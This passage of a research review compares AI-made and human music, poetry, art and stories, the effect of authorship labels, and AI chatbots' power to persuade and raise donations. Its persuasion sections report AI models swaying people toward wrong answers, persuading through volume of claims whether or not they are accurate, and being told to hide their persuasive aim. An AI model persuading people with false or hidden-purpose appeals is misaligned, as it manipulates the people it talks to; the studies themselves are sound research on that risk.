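Listeners preferred the AI track in the calm pair, but the two tracks tied on effectiveness. In the upbeat pair, they preferred the human track, which was also more effective. The combined results show listeners as a whole preferring the AI music while judging the human music more effective, but neither pair shows this pattern on its own.

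Some people answered the two questions differently. In the calm pair, 92 people preferred the AI track but only 69 called it more effective, so at least 23 preferred it without calling it more effective. The same calculation gives at least 30 people for the upbeat pair.

"Effective" was also a judgement about what the music conveyed, which can differ from what a listener felt. He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of 18 studies, stress that a person can recognise that a song is sad without becoming sad. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri measured felt emotion separately, by asking listeners to rate 14 kinds of feeling from 1 to 5 after each track. They found no general difference between AI and human music, but the human upbeat track scored higher for "energetic, lively" among listeners who heard the music without labels or with correct ones. Ratings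 of "relaxed, peaceful" did not differ significantly for the calm pair.

Tempo might explain the extra energy, since the human upbeat track ran at about 105 beats per minute and the AI one at about 91. One listener said the AI track sounded like it was made for an advertisement. With only one track on each side of the comparison, the study can't separate the effect of human or AI origin from other differences between the two pieces. This is a serious limitation because Mehr found that the specific song strongly shapes the response.

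The study also provides little evidence on whether either kind of music reduced anxiety. Listeners completed an anxiety questionnaire before the first track and after the last, by which time everyone had heard both kinds of music. Scores fell for 74 people, rose for 50 and stayed the same for 28.

### True and false labels

The researchers divided listeners into three groups to separate the effect of the sound from the effect of beliefs about who made it. One group saw correct labels, another saw swapped labels, and a third saw none. Each track therefore had some listeners who believed a human had composed it and others who believed AI had.

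Of the 51 people who knew the calm AI track's origin, 21 (41%) preferred it. When the labels were swapped and it appeared to be the human composition, 36 of 50 people (72%) preferred it. The paper's statistical model found no significant effect of labelling overall, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large between random groups of this size. Swapping the labels also presented the rival human track as AI-made, so the gap combines the effects of both label changes.

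Without labels, 35 of 51 people (69%) preferred the calm AI track, nearly as many as when it was labeled human-made. Of the 51, 40 wrongly guessed that a human had made it. A truthful label may therefore have led fewer people to prefer the track than would have based on its sound alone. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, likewise found that attributing music to AI can suppress the stories listeners imagine.

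The upbeat human track led on effectiveness by 37 to 11 with correct labels, 42 to 6 without labels, and 31 to 17 when listeners believed that AI had made it, so labels can't explain the result. Something in the track itself must have conveyed more energy, though the study can't show what it was.

### Other comparisons and newer generators

Most of the other direct comparisons that He and Sun review favour human music. In one study, 101 people had difficulty telling AI-made from human-made Japanese pop but judged the human excerpts more emotionally intense. In another, 283 people tried to identify the emotion in 16 human pieces and 16 made with Suno. They recognised ecstasy, rage and terror more accurately in the human music, but their accuracy for grief did not differ significantly.

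Human music also did better in two specialist genres. A group of 32 progressive metal listeners generally preferred human compositions, although some selected AI excerpts came close on particular qualities. Fifty musically knowledgeable listeners rated human string quartets and piano improvisations higher than computer-generated ones. These listeners may notice flaws that casual listeners would miss.

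As in the two main experiments, the AI and human pieces differed in melody, production and much else, which weakens these comparisons. Still, they make the arousal result from Barcelona look like an exception. None of them shows AI music moving people more than strong human music does, and a musical superstimulus would have to do at least that.

Music generators have improved since many of these tests. Fišer and colleagues used Stable Audio in the spring of 2024 and judged its next version much better. The Suno tracks in the relaxation study also date from 2024. The results therefore don't establish an upper limit on what AI music can do now.

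*Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reported that AI accounts for a third of new music uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. This low share is some evidence that AI songs are not generally irresistible, but new uploads also compete with decades of familiar recordings, and few songs of any kind find an audience without promotion. A small number of AI tracks could also be very powerful even if the average is low.

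### Liking a track and feeling its effect

The gap between preference and effectiveness matters for training. Suppose that a company uses listeners' choices to fit a reward model. A common method gives each track a score r, such that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their votes:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

The calm AI track leads its human rival by ln(92/49) = 0.63 on preference but has no lead on effectiveness. Training a generator on preference would therefore push it towards whatever listeners liked about the AI track, with no expected gain in calm. In the upbeat pair, the human track leads by 0.26 on preference and 1.17 on effectiveness, so training on preference would reflect less than a quarter of the human track's advantage in conveying energy.

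Two pairs of tracks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a system tuned to listeners' preferences does not necessarily maximise emotional effect. People may choose a track for its melody or polish, or because it stays pleasantly in the background. Developers already train music generators on human feedback. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri criticise the evaluation of one such system, MusicRL, for using a single five-point rating that combines sound quality, faithfulness to the prompt and general appeal. A rise in that score could come from cleaner sound alone.

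A developer could train a music model directly to produce stronger emotion, using arousal ratings or bodily measures. That might produce music that people like less. In the Barcelona experiment, the AI soundtracks scored higher on arousal without making the experience more pleasant, and the researchers did not ask whether participants wanted to hear them again. A system rewarded only for arousal could learn to make tense or startling music, which is the opposite of what someone trying to relax wants.

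## Poems, stories and paintings judged with and without the author's name

In the relaxation study, a label changed how many listeners preferred the same piece of music. Researchers therefore test separately which poems, stories and paintings people prefer without knowing who made them, and how their response changes when they are told. In blind tests people have often preferred the AI work, although the human works were seldom made to please a general audience. Most experiments find that people respond slightly less to a work when they believe AI made it, whether or not it did.

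### Imitations of famous poets

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the best-known blind test in November 2024, using ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model by then. They used it to generate short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it produced for each. They compared these with five real poems by each poet.

Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 people each read the ten poems for one poet and guessed which were real. They were right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With more than 16,000 guesses, that gap is unlikely to be luck. Readers seem to have mistaken obscurity for a sign of AI. The poem they most often attributed to AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript".

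Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm, originality and how moving the poem was. Those who weren't told whether a person or AI wrote the poems rated the AI poems higher on average. Porter and Machery think this is because the AI poems were easier to understand. The imitation of Sylvia Plath, for example, is openly sad in nearly every line, so even a reader with no time to analyze it will notice the sadness.

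*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) accepts that explanation but disputes the claim that nobody can tell the poems apart. Davis, a computer scientist, proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly sorts about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones. So the poems did differ in form, but readers didn't know what to look for. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with their poet. The more experienced readers did no better, though probably few of them were experts.

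The preference for the AI poems is also less surprising than the headlines suggested. Davis points out that most of the ten poets did not write for mass appeal, and that Rudyard Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. The rating experiment used only five AI poems and five human ones, so one or two difficult poems could have lowered the human average. Readers liked easy verse before AI. In 1929 the critic I. A. Richards published students' responses to thirteen poems they had read without the poets' names. The students gave a sentimental ballad a good deal of praise and responded coolly to a sonnet by John Donne.

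### Paintings: two studies that disagree

Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues paired 50 AI-generated pictures with human paintings for *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They prompted DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, for pictures such as a still life in the style of Paul Cézanne, and matched each result with a famous painter's lesser-known work that had similar colours, style and composition. Participants from an Australian university, 127 in all, chose the picture they liked more in each pair without knowing that AI had made any of them. Another 137 knew that one picture in each pair was AI-made and tried to find it.

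The first group chose the AI picture more often than chance would predict (d = 0.48). Here d is the average score's distance above 50%, divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores, so it measures how consistent the preference was across people, not how strong it was. For example, if the standard deviation were ten percentage points, a d of 0.48 would mean that people chose the AI picture in about 55% of pairs. The second group picked out the AI picture more often than chance would predict, but less consistently (d = 0.31).

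The AI pictures that the first group liked most were also easier for the second group to identify as AI-made (r = 0.42), so some visible quality may have made them both more attractive and easier to recognize. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that the generator, trained on widely admired art, extrapolates or exploits biases in human perception. That comes close to calling the pictures superstimuli, but nobody has identified the quality or varied it on its own.

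The comparison also favoured the AI pictures in some ways. Participants saw every picture at 200 by 200 pixels, about the size of a thumbnail, which hides brushwork but preserves bright colour and clear composition. The researchers also picked one of the several images DALL·E 2 generated for each prompt, and paired it with a painting chosen for its resemblance to that image rather than its quality.

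Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, came to the opposite conclusion. They had 250 people rate art on a scale and 102 people choose between two works, and the two methods gave conflicting results. The people who chose between works preferred human art, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that rating scales may not be sensitive enough to detect this preference reliably. Someone might rate two paintings five out of seven and still prefer one of them.

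The two studies probably disagree because they used different pictures. The choice of method can't explain it, since van Hees and colleagues also used direct choices. Counting choices also can't identify a superstimulus, because it doesn't measure how strongly viewers prefer a picture. If every viewer liked the AI picture only slightly more, all of them would choose it, and it would score 100% despite the trivial difference in feeling.

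### The argument that language models write kitsch

Readers' liking for AI work sits oddly with the common complaint that it is hollow. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, think that both reactions are right. Their argument has four steps:

1. Kitsch depicts subjects that stir emotions nearly everyone shares, such as love, family or nostalgia. It does so competently and in a conventional style, so that people recognise the subject at once, and it adds nothing to what they already felt about it. Klinge and colleagues take these criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka.
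2. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. This training rewards common continuations, so the model learns competent, conventional prose, and broad emotions turn up more often than rare and complicated ones.
3. Developers then use RLHF to make the model produce answers that people like, which rewards mass appeal directly.
4. The model has no inner life, and so no experience of its own to convey. Nothing pulls it away from the conventional and the popular.

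Psychological research gives the third step some support. People tend to like what they can take in easily, including familiar symbols, typical examples of a category and shapes with clear outlines. According to the hedonic fluency model, liking rises steadily with ease of processing. The appeal of faces that are closer to average than most fits the same pattern.

The second step is weaker than it looks. A model predicts what is likely in a given context, and the most likely continuation of an experimental novel is more experimental prose. Conventional writing is therefore a default that a user can at least partly change. The fourth step rests on a contested view of what a model is, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a reader of an unsigned story sees only the words, which can be conventional whatever produced them.

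To find out whether readers notice, Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reduce each story to a one-sentence premise and write a new story from the premise alone. In a pilot study, 60 readers split almost evenly on which story in a pair was kitschier, but they meant different things by the word. In the main study, 101 new readers first chose one of four definitions, then said which story was kitschier and which they had enjoyed more.

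The table gives the results for each definition. The last two columns are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between readers and between story pairs.

| What the reader meant by kitsch | Readers | Judged the AI story kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more after judging the human story kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more after judging the AI story kitschier |
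|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The first two definitions match the scholarly ones, and readers who chose them usually found the AI story kitschier. But readers as a whole enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of the comparisons. The margin of error, about four percentage points either way, doesn't account for each reader voting about five times, but doubling it would still leave a clear majority. The AI stories were compared with prize-winning stories, a higher standard than most comparisons of this kind have set.

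However, the way the team made the AI stories may have added some of the sentimentality. In one human original, a drunken father stands in a playground screaming his daughter's name while other parents gather up their children. GPT-4o's one-sentence summary left out these details and described a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss". From that summary, the model wrote a story about a man who clutches his dead daughter's toy lion and finally resolves to change. Human writers given only that sentence might have written something similar, and asking some to try would show how much of the kitsch comes from the model.

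The experiment doesn't show that RLHF is the cause either, because it didn't compare stories from the same model before and after that training. It also doesn't show which stories experienced readers would prefer. The participants were ordinary readers recruited online, and the competition's jury had chosen the human stories over other entries, not over GPT-4o's. Stronger models have appeared since, and their stories may be less predictable or please readers even more.

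### Pleasing people and moving them

Klinge and colleagues asked readers which story they enjoyed, but not which one moved them. Greeting-card verse, for example, pleases many people but makes few of them cry. If readers prefer text that is easy to process, they should like typical text more than exaggerated text.

Kitsch is conventional in form, but its content can still be excessive. The daughter in GPT-4o's story is five years old and has golden curls, and her father had won the lion for her at a fair. Each detail reliably triggers emotion, and piling them up is a kind of exaggeration. Klinge and colleagues connect kitsch with Lorenz's baby schema.

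The poem study offers a little evidence on this point. Readers rated the poems on 14 qualities, two of which were "moving" and "mood or emotion", and Porter and Machery report that the AI poems scored higher on all of them. But readers are unlikely to be moved by a poem they can't follow, so a poem doesn't have to be unusually moving to outscore difficult ones. A proper test would compare AI stories with the books and films that people choose when they want to cry. Researchers could also make one story more sentimental in steps to see whether readers become more moved or start to laugh.

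The readers in the "bad art" row use "kitsch" to mean bad, so they would naturally apply the word to whichever story they disliked. Their row therefore doesn't show that people turn against kitsch once they recognise it. The other groups tended to enjoy the AI story more when they found it kitschier.

Ortlieb and the psychologist Claus-Christian Carbon have proposed that people's appetite for kitsch grows when they feel vulnerable and dependent, and shrinks when they feel secure. If so, the readers who respond most to easy comfort would also be the least able to resist any manipulation that comes with it. The story experiment didn't measure how secure its readers felt, so this remains a hypothesis.

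### What changes when people believe that AI made the work

*AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes five experiments on the label effect that Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon ran with more than 1,500 people. At two art museums, visitors looked at paintings of suffering people, such as miners and survivors of disasters. AI had made all the images, but half the visitors were told the artist was someone called Jamie Kendricks. Those visitors felt more empathy for the people in the pictures than those who were told the truth.

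The second experiment used paintings by human artists, and attributing them to AI again lowered empathy. In the third, readers felt less awe at a poem when they thought a program had written it, and the drop in awe statistically accounted for the drop in empathy. In the fourth, passers-by in an office building lobby looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then give part of their payment to charity. Those who believed AI had made the painting were less likely to give anything. In the last experiment, people who believed AI had made a painting of tsunami survivors found it less vast and less challenging to their view of the world.

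The donations are the most important result because they show that the label changed what people did as well as what they reported. The explanation based on awe is less certain, because the researchers measured awe but did not change it independently. Lower awe may be just one sign of general disappointment. All the paintings also showed suffering, and a label might matter less for other subjects, such as a puppy.

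The size of the effect is clearer from research on writing. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) gave 1,383 Americans a ChatGPT text on the moon landing, Amelia Earhart or the Mona Lisa, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "an author". The attribution made no significant difference. They then gave 1,342 people a ChatGPT poem about regret, memory or impermanence. People who knew ChatGPT had written it rated the poem lower for creativity (d = 0.18), quality (d = 0.14) and enjoyment (d = 0.14) than people who thought a poet had. Each poem had nearly identical first-person and third-person versions, and most of the penalty fell on the first-person one. Readers may object more when a program claims to feel regret than when it describes someone else's.

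Later evidence did not support that explanation well. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reported sixteen experiments on creative writing. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports 27,000 participants and an average penalty of 6.2%, or about 0.3 of a point for a text that would otherwise score five out of seven. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human qualities and describing the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. In one experiment, falsely labelling prize-winning human stories as AI-generated lowered readers' opinion of them too. Readers seemed to mark the work down because they found it less authentic.

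The effect is similar in size for music. Wu and Holmes played 300 people eight piano pieces, four by human composers and four by AI, under labels that were sometimes false. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. They rated their imaginative engagement at 3.42 out of 6 for the pieces labelled human and 3.23 for those labelled AI, a difference of roughly 0.17 standard deviations. Whether the composer was actually human or AI made no detectable difference. Listeners sensed less intent to express something in the pieces labelled AI, which may explain why they imagined less.

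A newer experiment appears to contradict this. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) had 400 people listen to three songs in Norwegian, which none of them understood. Half read that a human musician had made the songs, and half that an AI model had. The two groups did not differ significantly in how moved they felt, how much they liked the songs or how beautiful they found them. Reading that the musician or model had behaved badly did lower the ratings.

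But the estimates in that experiment all point towards a penalty for the AI label. When the description was morally neutral, listeners who thought AI had made the songs felt 4.3 points less moved on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error from 10.4 points less to 1.8 points more. The team had planned for an effect equivalent to d ≈ 0.3, twice the penalty Raj and colleagues found for enjoying poems. The result is therefore compatible with a small label effect or none.

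Belief that the person is real might matter more for sexual images. In *Real is the new sexy* (Marini, Ansani and colleagues, 2024), 57 heterosexual adults looked at 60 real photographs of models in underwear or swimwear. The researchers told them that AI had made some of the pictures, and they rated how real each one seemed and how much it aroused them. Pictures that seemed more real aroused them more (d = 0.34). Men's estimated arousal was 2.69 out of 6 for pictures they found unusually artificial and 3.28 for pictures they found unusually real. Arousal could also have made the pictures seem more real.

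The second study was meant to test whether believing a photograph is real increases arousal or arousal makes people believe it is real. It showed 108 people the same photographs, presenting half as real and half as AI-made. The text reports higher arousal for the photographs presented as real (d = 0.43), but the averages in the paper's table show higher arousal for those presented as AI-made. One of the two must be wrong, so the study can't yet show that belief causes arousal.

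### How far labels would protect people

A label can weaken a response, but these penalties are too small to cancel a strong preference. Suppose that readers' enjoyment of a story varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the AI story's average is higher by δ. The share of readers who prefer the AI story is then

share = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 67% in the story experiment corresponds to a δ of about 0.62. Subtracting a label penalty of 0.14 leaves 0.48, and the share falls only to about 63%. The penalty may be larger when people see two labelled works side by side, as they did in the relaxation study, where truthful labels went with a much bigger fall in preference for the calm AI track.

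Knowing that something is artificial also doesn't stop people from responding to it. Marini and colleagues give the example of Anna Karenina, for whom readers feel empathy although they know she never existed. They add that labels can help only if people correctly judge which images are real and which are artificial. People often get this wrong. The readers of the imitation poems did worse than chance, and Wu and Holmes found that listeners often suspected that a computer had made music that was entirely human. The stronger their suspicion, the less likely they were to imagine a story, so some of the penalty falls on human artists when nobody knows the origin of a work.

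False labels are a more direct threat. AI images in a museum moved people more when they carried the false name Jamie Kendricks. This gives anyone who wants to exploit people's sympathy a reason to invent an artist. A rule requiring labels would mainly restrain people who were already willing to be honest.

The penalty could also fade as people get used to AI work. Raj and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when readers who knew AI tools well penalised first-person poems less. Their later experiments found no such decline up to June 2024, and Michigan Ross says it is an open question whether the penalty will last. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite research in which listeners rated classical music lower when they thought AI had made it, but not electronic music. People already expect machines in electronic music, and the penalty might disappear in illustration or popular fiction if people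 come to expect them there too.

Even if people notice and believe a label, it shows only where the work came from. In the office lobby, the label made people less likely to give money after seeing a painting of disaster survivors, and it would do so whether the disaster was real or invented. Disclosure in advertising has the same problem, because whether a picture is AI-made or a photograph doesn't determine whether the claim it illustrates is true.

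## Chatbots that argue politics and raise donations

Most of the experiments on pictures, music and writing measured what people felt or which work they preferred, while research on persuasion measures whether a message or conversation changed what people think or do. In text conversations, AI has been more persuasive than human experts who had prepared and stood to win money, though it is less clear that emotion contributed much to the result.

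### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in agreement beyond the control group's.

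All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and the other groups argued the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the random workers, the best persuader won £1,000.

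| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
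| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the second experiment alone, while the others combine all three, so it is not exactly comparable with them. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far they had moved the other person in each earlier conversation, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was within the margin of error. In the main analysis, no individual human persuader scored above the AI average.

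Earlier research had mostly found AI and humans about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people intended to do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only newer systems and found seven suitable studies with 17,422 people. The average AI advantage was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations.

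That average combines widely varying results, including some for static messages written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. One of the seven studies already favoured AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people paid to sway quiz-takers, whether towards the right answer or a wrong one. Better models and live conversation may both have contributed to the change since then, but seven studies are too few to separate their effects.

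### Slowing the AI to human speed

In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added an AI limited to roughly human speed and reply length.

Speed was easy to control, because software could hold back each reply for about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers let the errors cancel out by setting a new target each day:

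ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of conversations already collected, and ℓ is the model's next target length. If the debaters averaged 50 words and the model averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, the target for the second half would be 40.

The limited AI averaged 55 words, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The limited AI kept people talking for as many turns as the unrestricted AI, so the number of turns can't explain why it lost its lead.

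The limit also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. On 100-point scales, participants rated the limited AI nearly 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. The researchers take these results as evidence that the AI's lead came from information. But the limit removed about four-fifths of the words in each reply, along with any praise, reassurance or emotional appeal they contained. The experiment shows that the amount and speed of the writing matter, but not which part of the writing gave the AI its lead.

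### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in 2026, or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave an extra 6.6% of the bonus, and people who talked to the AI gave an extra 21.3%. The difference was 14.7 percentage points, or about 15 pence per person. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

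Participants also rated their partner on seven things that might prompt a donation, including emotional activation, or how much the conversation stirred their feelings. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, and participants also found it more empathetic. The largest gaps were for helping people form a concrete plan to give (15.0 points), leading them through a series of small commitments (12.6) and showing what a donation achieves (10.3).

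These ratings are the study's best evidence that emotion contributed, but the evidence is weak because, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, people persuaded by a conversation may rate everything about it highly. The researchers had also told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, rather than stir emotion. But facts and emotion are hard to separate in fundraising, since a fact about what a pound buys for a hungry child is also an emotional appeal.

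### What remained months later

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Among 2,782 people who had discussed policies 5 to 10 months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. People from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

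Opinions seem to fall back quickly at first and then more slowly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 people, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The later study found that about 15% remained. The two studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is only rough.

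A lasting effect of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if it reached enough people. Repeated conversations might renew the effect, but nobody has tested this over months. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not.

### Whether facts or feelings changed people's minds

The 2025 study compared eight persuasion prompts, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, shifted opinions by 8.34 points. A prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.60 points. Two prompts based on more personal techniques did worse than the basic one: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences, listens without judging and exchanges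 personal stories. Deep canvassing may be much less effective in text, or when the persuader has no personal experiences to share.

Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. The newest version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

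The number of claims was even more closely related to persuasion in the 2026 contest with experts. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect when measured on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the limited one and shifted opinions by 4.2 points more, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

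Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, explaining 75% of the variation. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

The human conversations also provide little evidence that emotional persuasion works better than facts. In 71% of them, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the researchers told every AI in the policy experiments to use information, so they never tested an emotionally persuasive AI against the experts.

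The number of claims could be an exaggerated feature, like the size of the giant plaster eggs in the bird experiments. People may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Among humans this is often reasonable, because someone who can produce dozens of relevant facts in a conversation probably knows the subject. But an AI can produce 37 claims whether or not the case is good.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation along with two others. Each claim may persuade a little by itself, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular listener. If either is right, the AI persuades by making a fuller case, and the idea of a superstimulus isn't needed to explain the effect. The weak role of accuracy doesn't show which explanation is correct, since people who can't check a claim will respond to false ones under all three.

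### A study in which facts did not help

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the information prompt from the 2025 study. Their two experiments, with 19,145 people, covered the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, AI conversations persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. The information prompt had no overall benefit, and its effect depended on the model. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

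To find out why, the researchers had another AI model rate ten persuasive strategies in 4,790 conversations. Without the information prompt, the models appealed more to morals and values and used fewer sources and numbers. Conversations with more sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive. The most persuasive conversations were those in which the model urged people to act, for instance by calling a politician. Conversations in which it directly challenged the person's position were less persuasive.

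This weakens the claim that persuasion always comes from facts, but it doesn't show that moral appeals persuade people. The researchers did not assign the ten strategies at random, and a model may suggest calling a politician only after the person has begun to agree. The rating for sources and numbers also measured how prominent they were in a conversation, not how many claims it contained, and a conversation could include many claims without a named source or statistic.

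### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, such as one against facial recognition or one for better treatment of pigs. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

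The second experiment compared eight strategies. In one, emotional activation, the model was told to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid images, the perspective of those affected and a sense of injustice.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing (pp) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 |
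| Emotional activation and three others | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing attitudes to the petition but the worst for getting signatures, though they still had most of the others' effect there. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so two equally good ones could differ by about four points by chance. In the first experiment, the information prompt did about as well on signatures as the others (12 points against 13). The results therefore show that emotional appeals can move people to act, but not that they do so better than most other methods.

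The researchers found no correlation between how much a strategy changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced. The estimate was 0.18, but with only eight strategies the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The evidence on who responded is more helpful. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from supporters, who need a reason to act now more than they need new facts.

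The instructions also told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. For Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion includes being transparent about one's goals, so a conversation could fail that standard even if every claim in it were true.

### Adding emotion on its own

A better test of emotion varies how emotional an argument is without changing its content. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) did this by having AI rewrite English and German arguments. In more than half of cases, changing the emotional intensity made no difference to how convincing people found the argument. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. But people can find an argument more convincing without changing their minds, and the study did not test emotional appeals in conversation.

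Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, tested emotional language in a charity appeal. They built eight chatbots, one for each combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people spent three minutes with one chatbot and then decided how much of a €10 allocation to give to a fictional wildlife charity. Donations did not differ significantly between the emotional and rational chatbots. The pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, but the difference was only just at the usual threshold for significance. People also trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and felt worse after talking to them.

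People gave about €1.89 more for each additional point of empathy they reported. This doesn't show that empathy caused the donations, because participants reported it after deciding how much to give, and generous people may feel more empathy anyway. The study may have found no difference between emotional and rational chatbots partly because the chatbots were too alike. In a separate check, fewer than half the people who talked to a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational.

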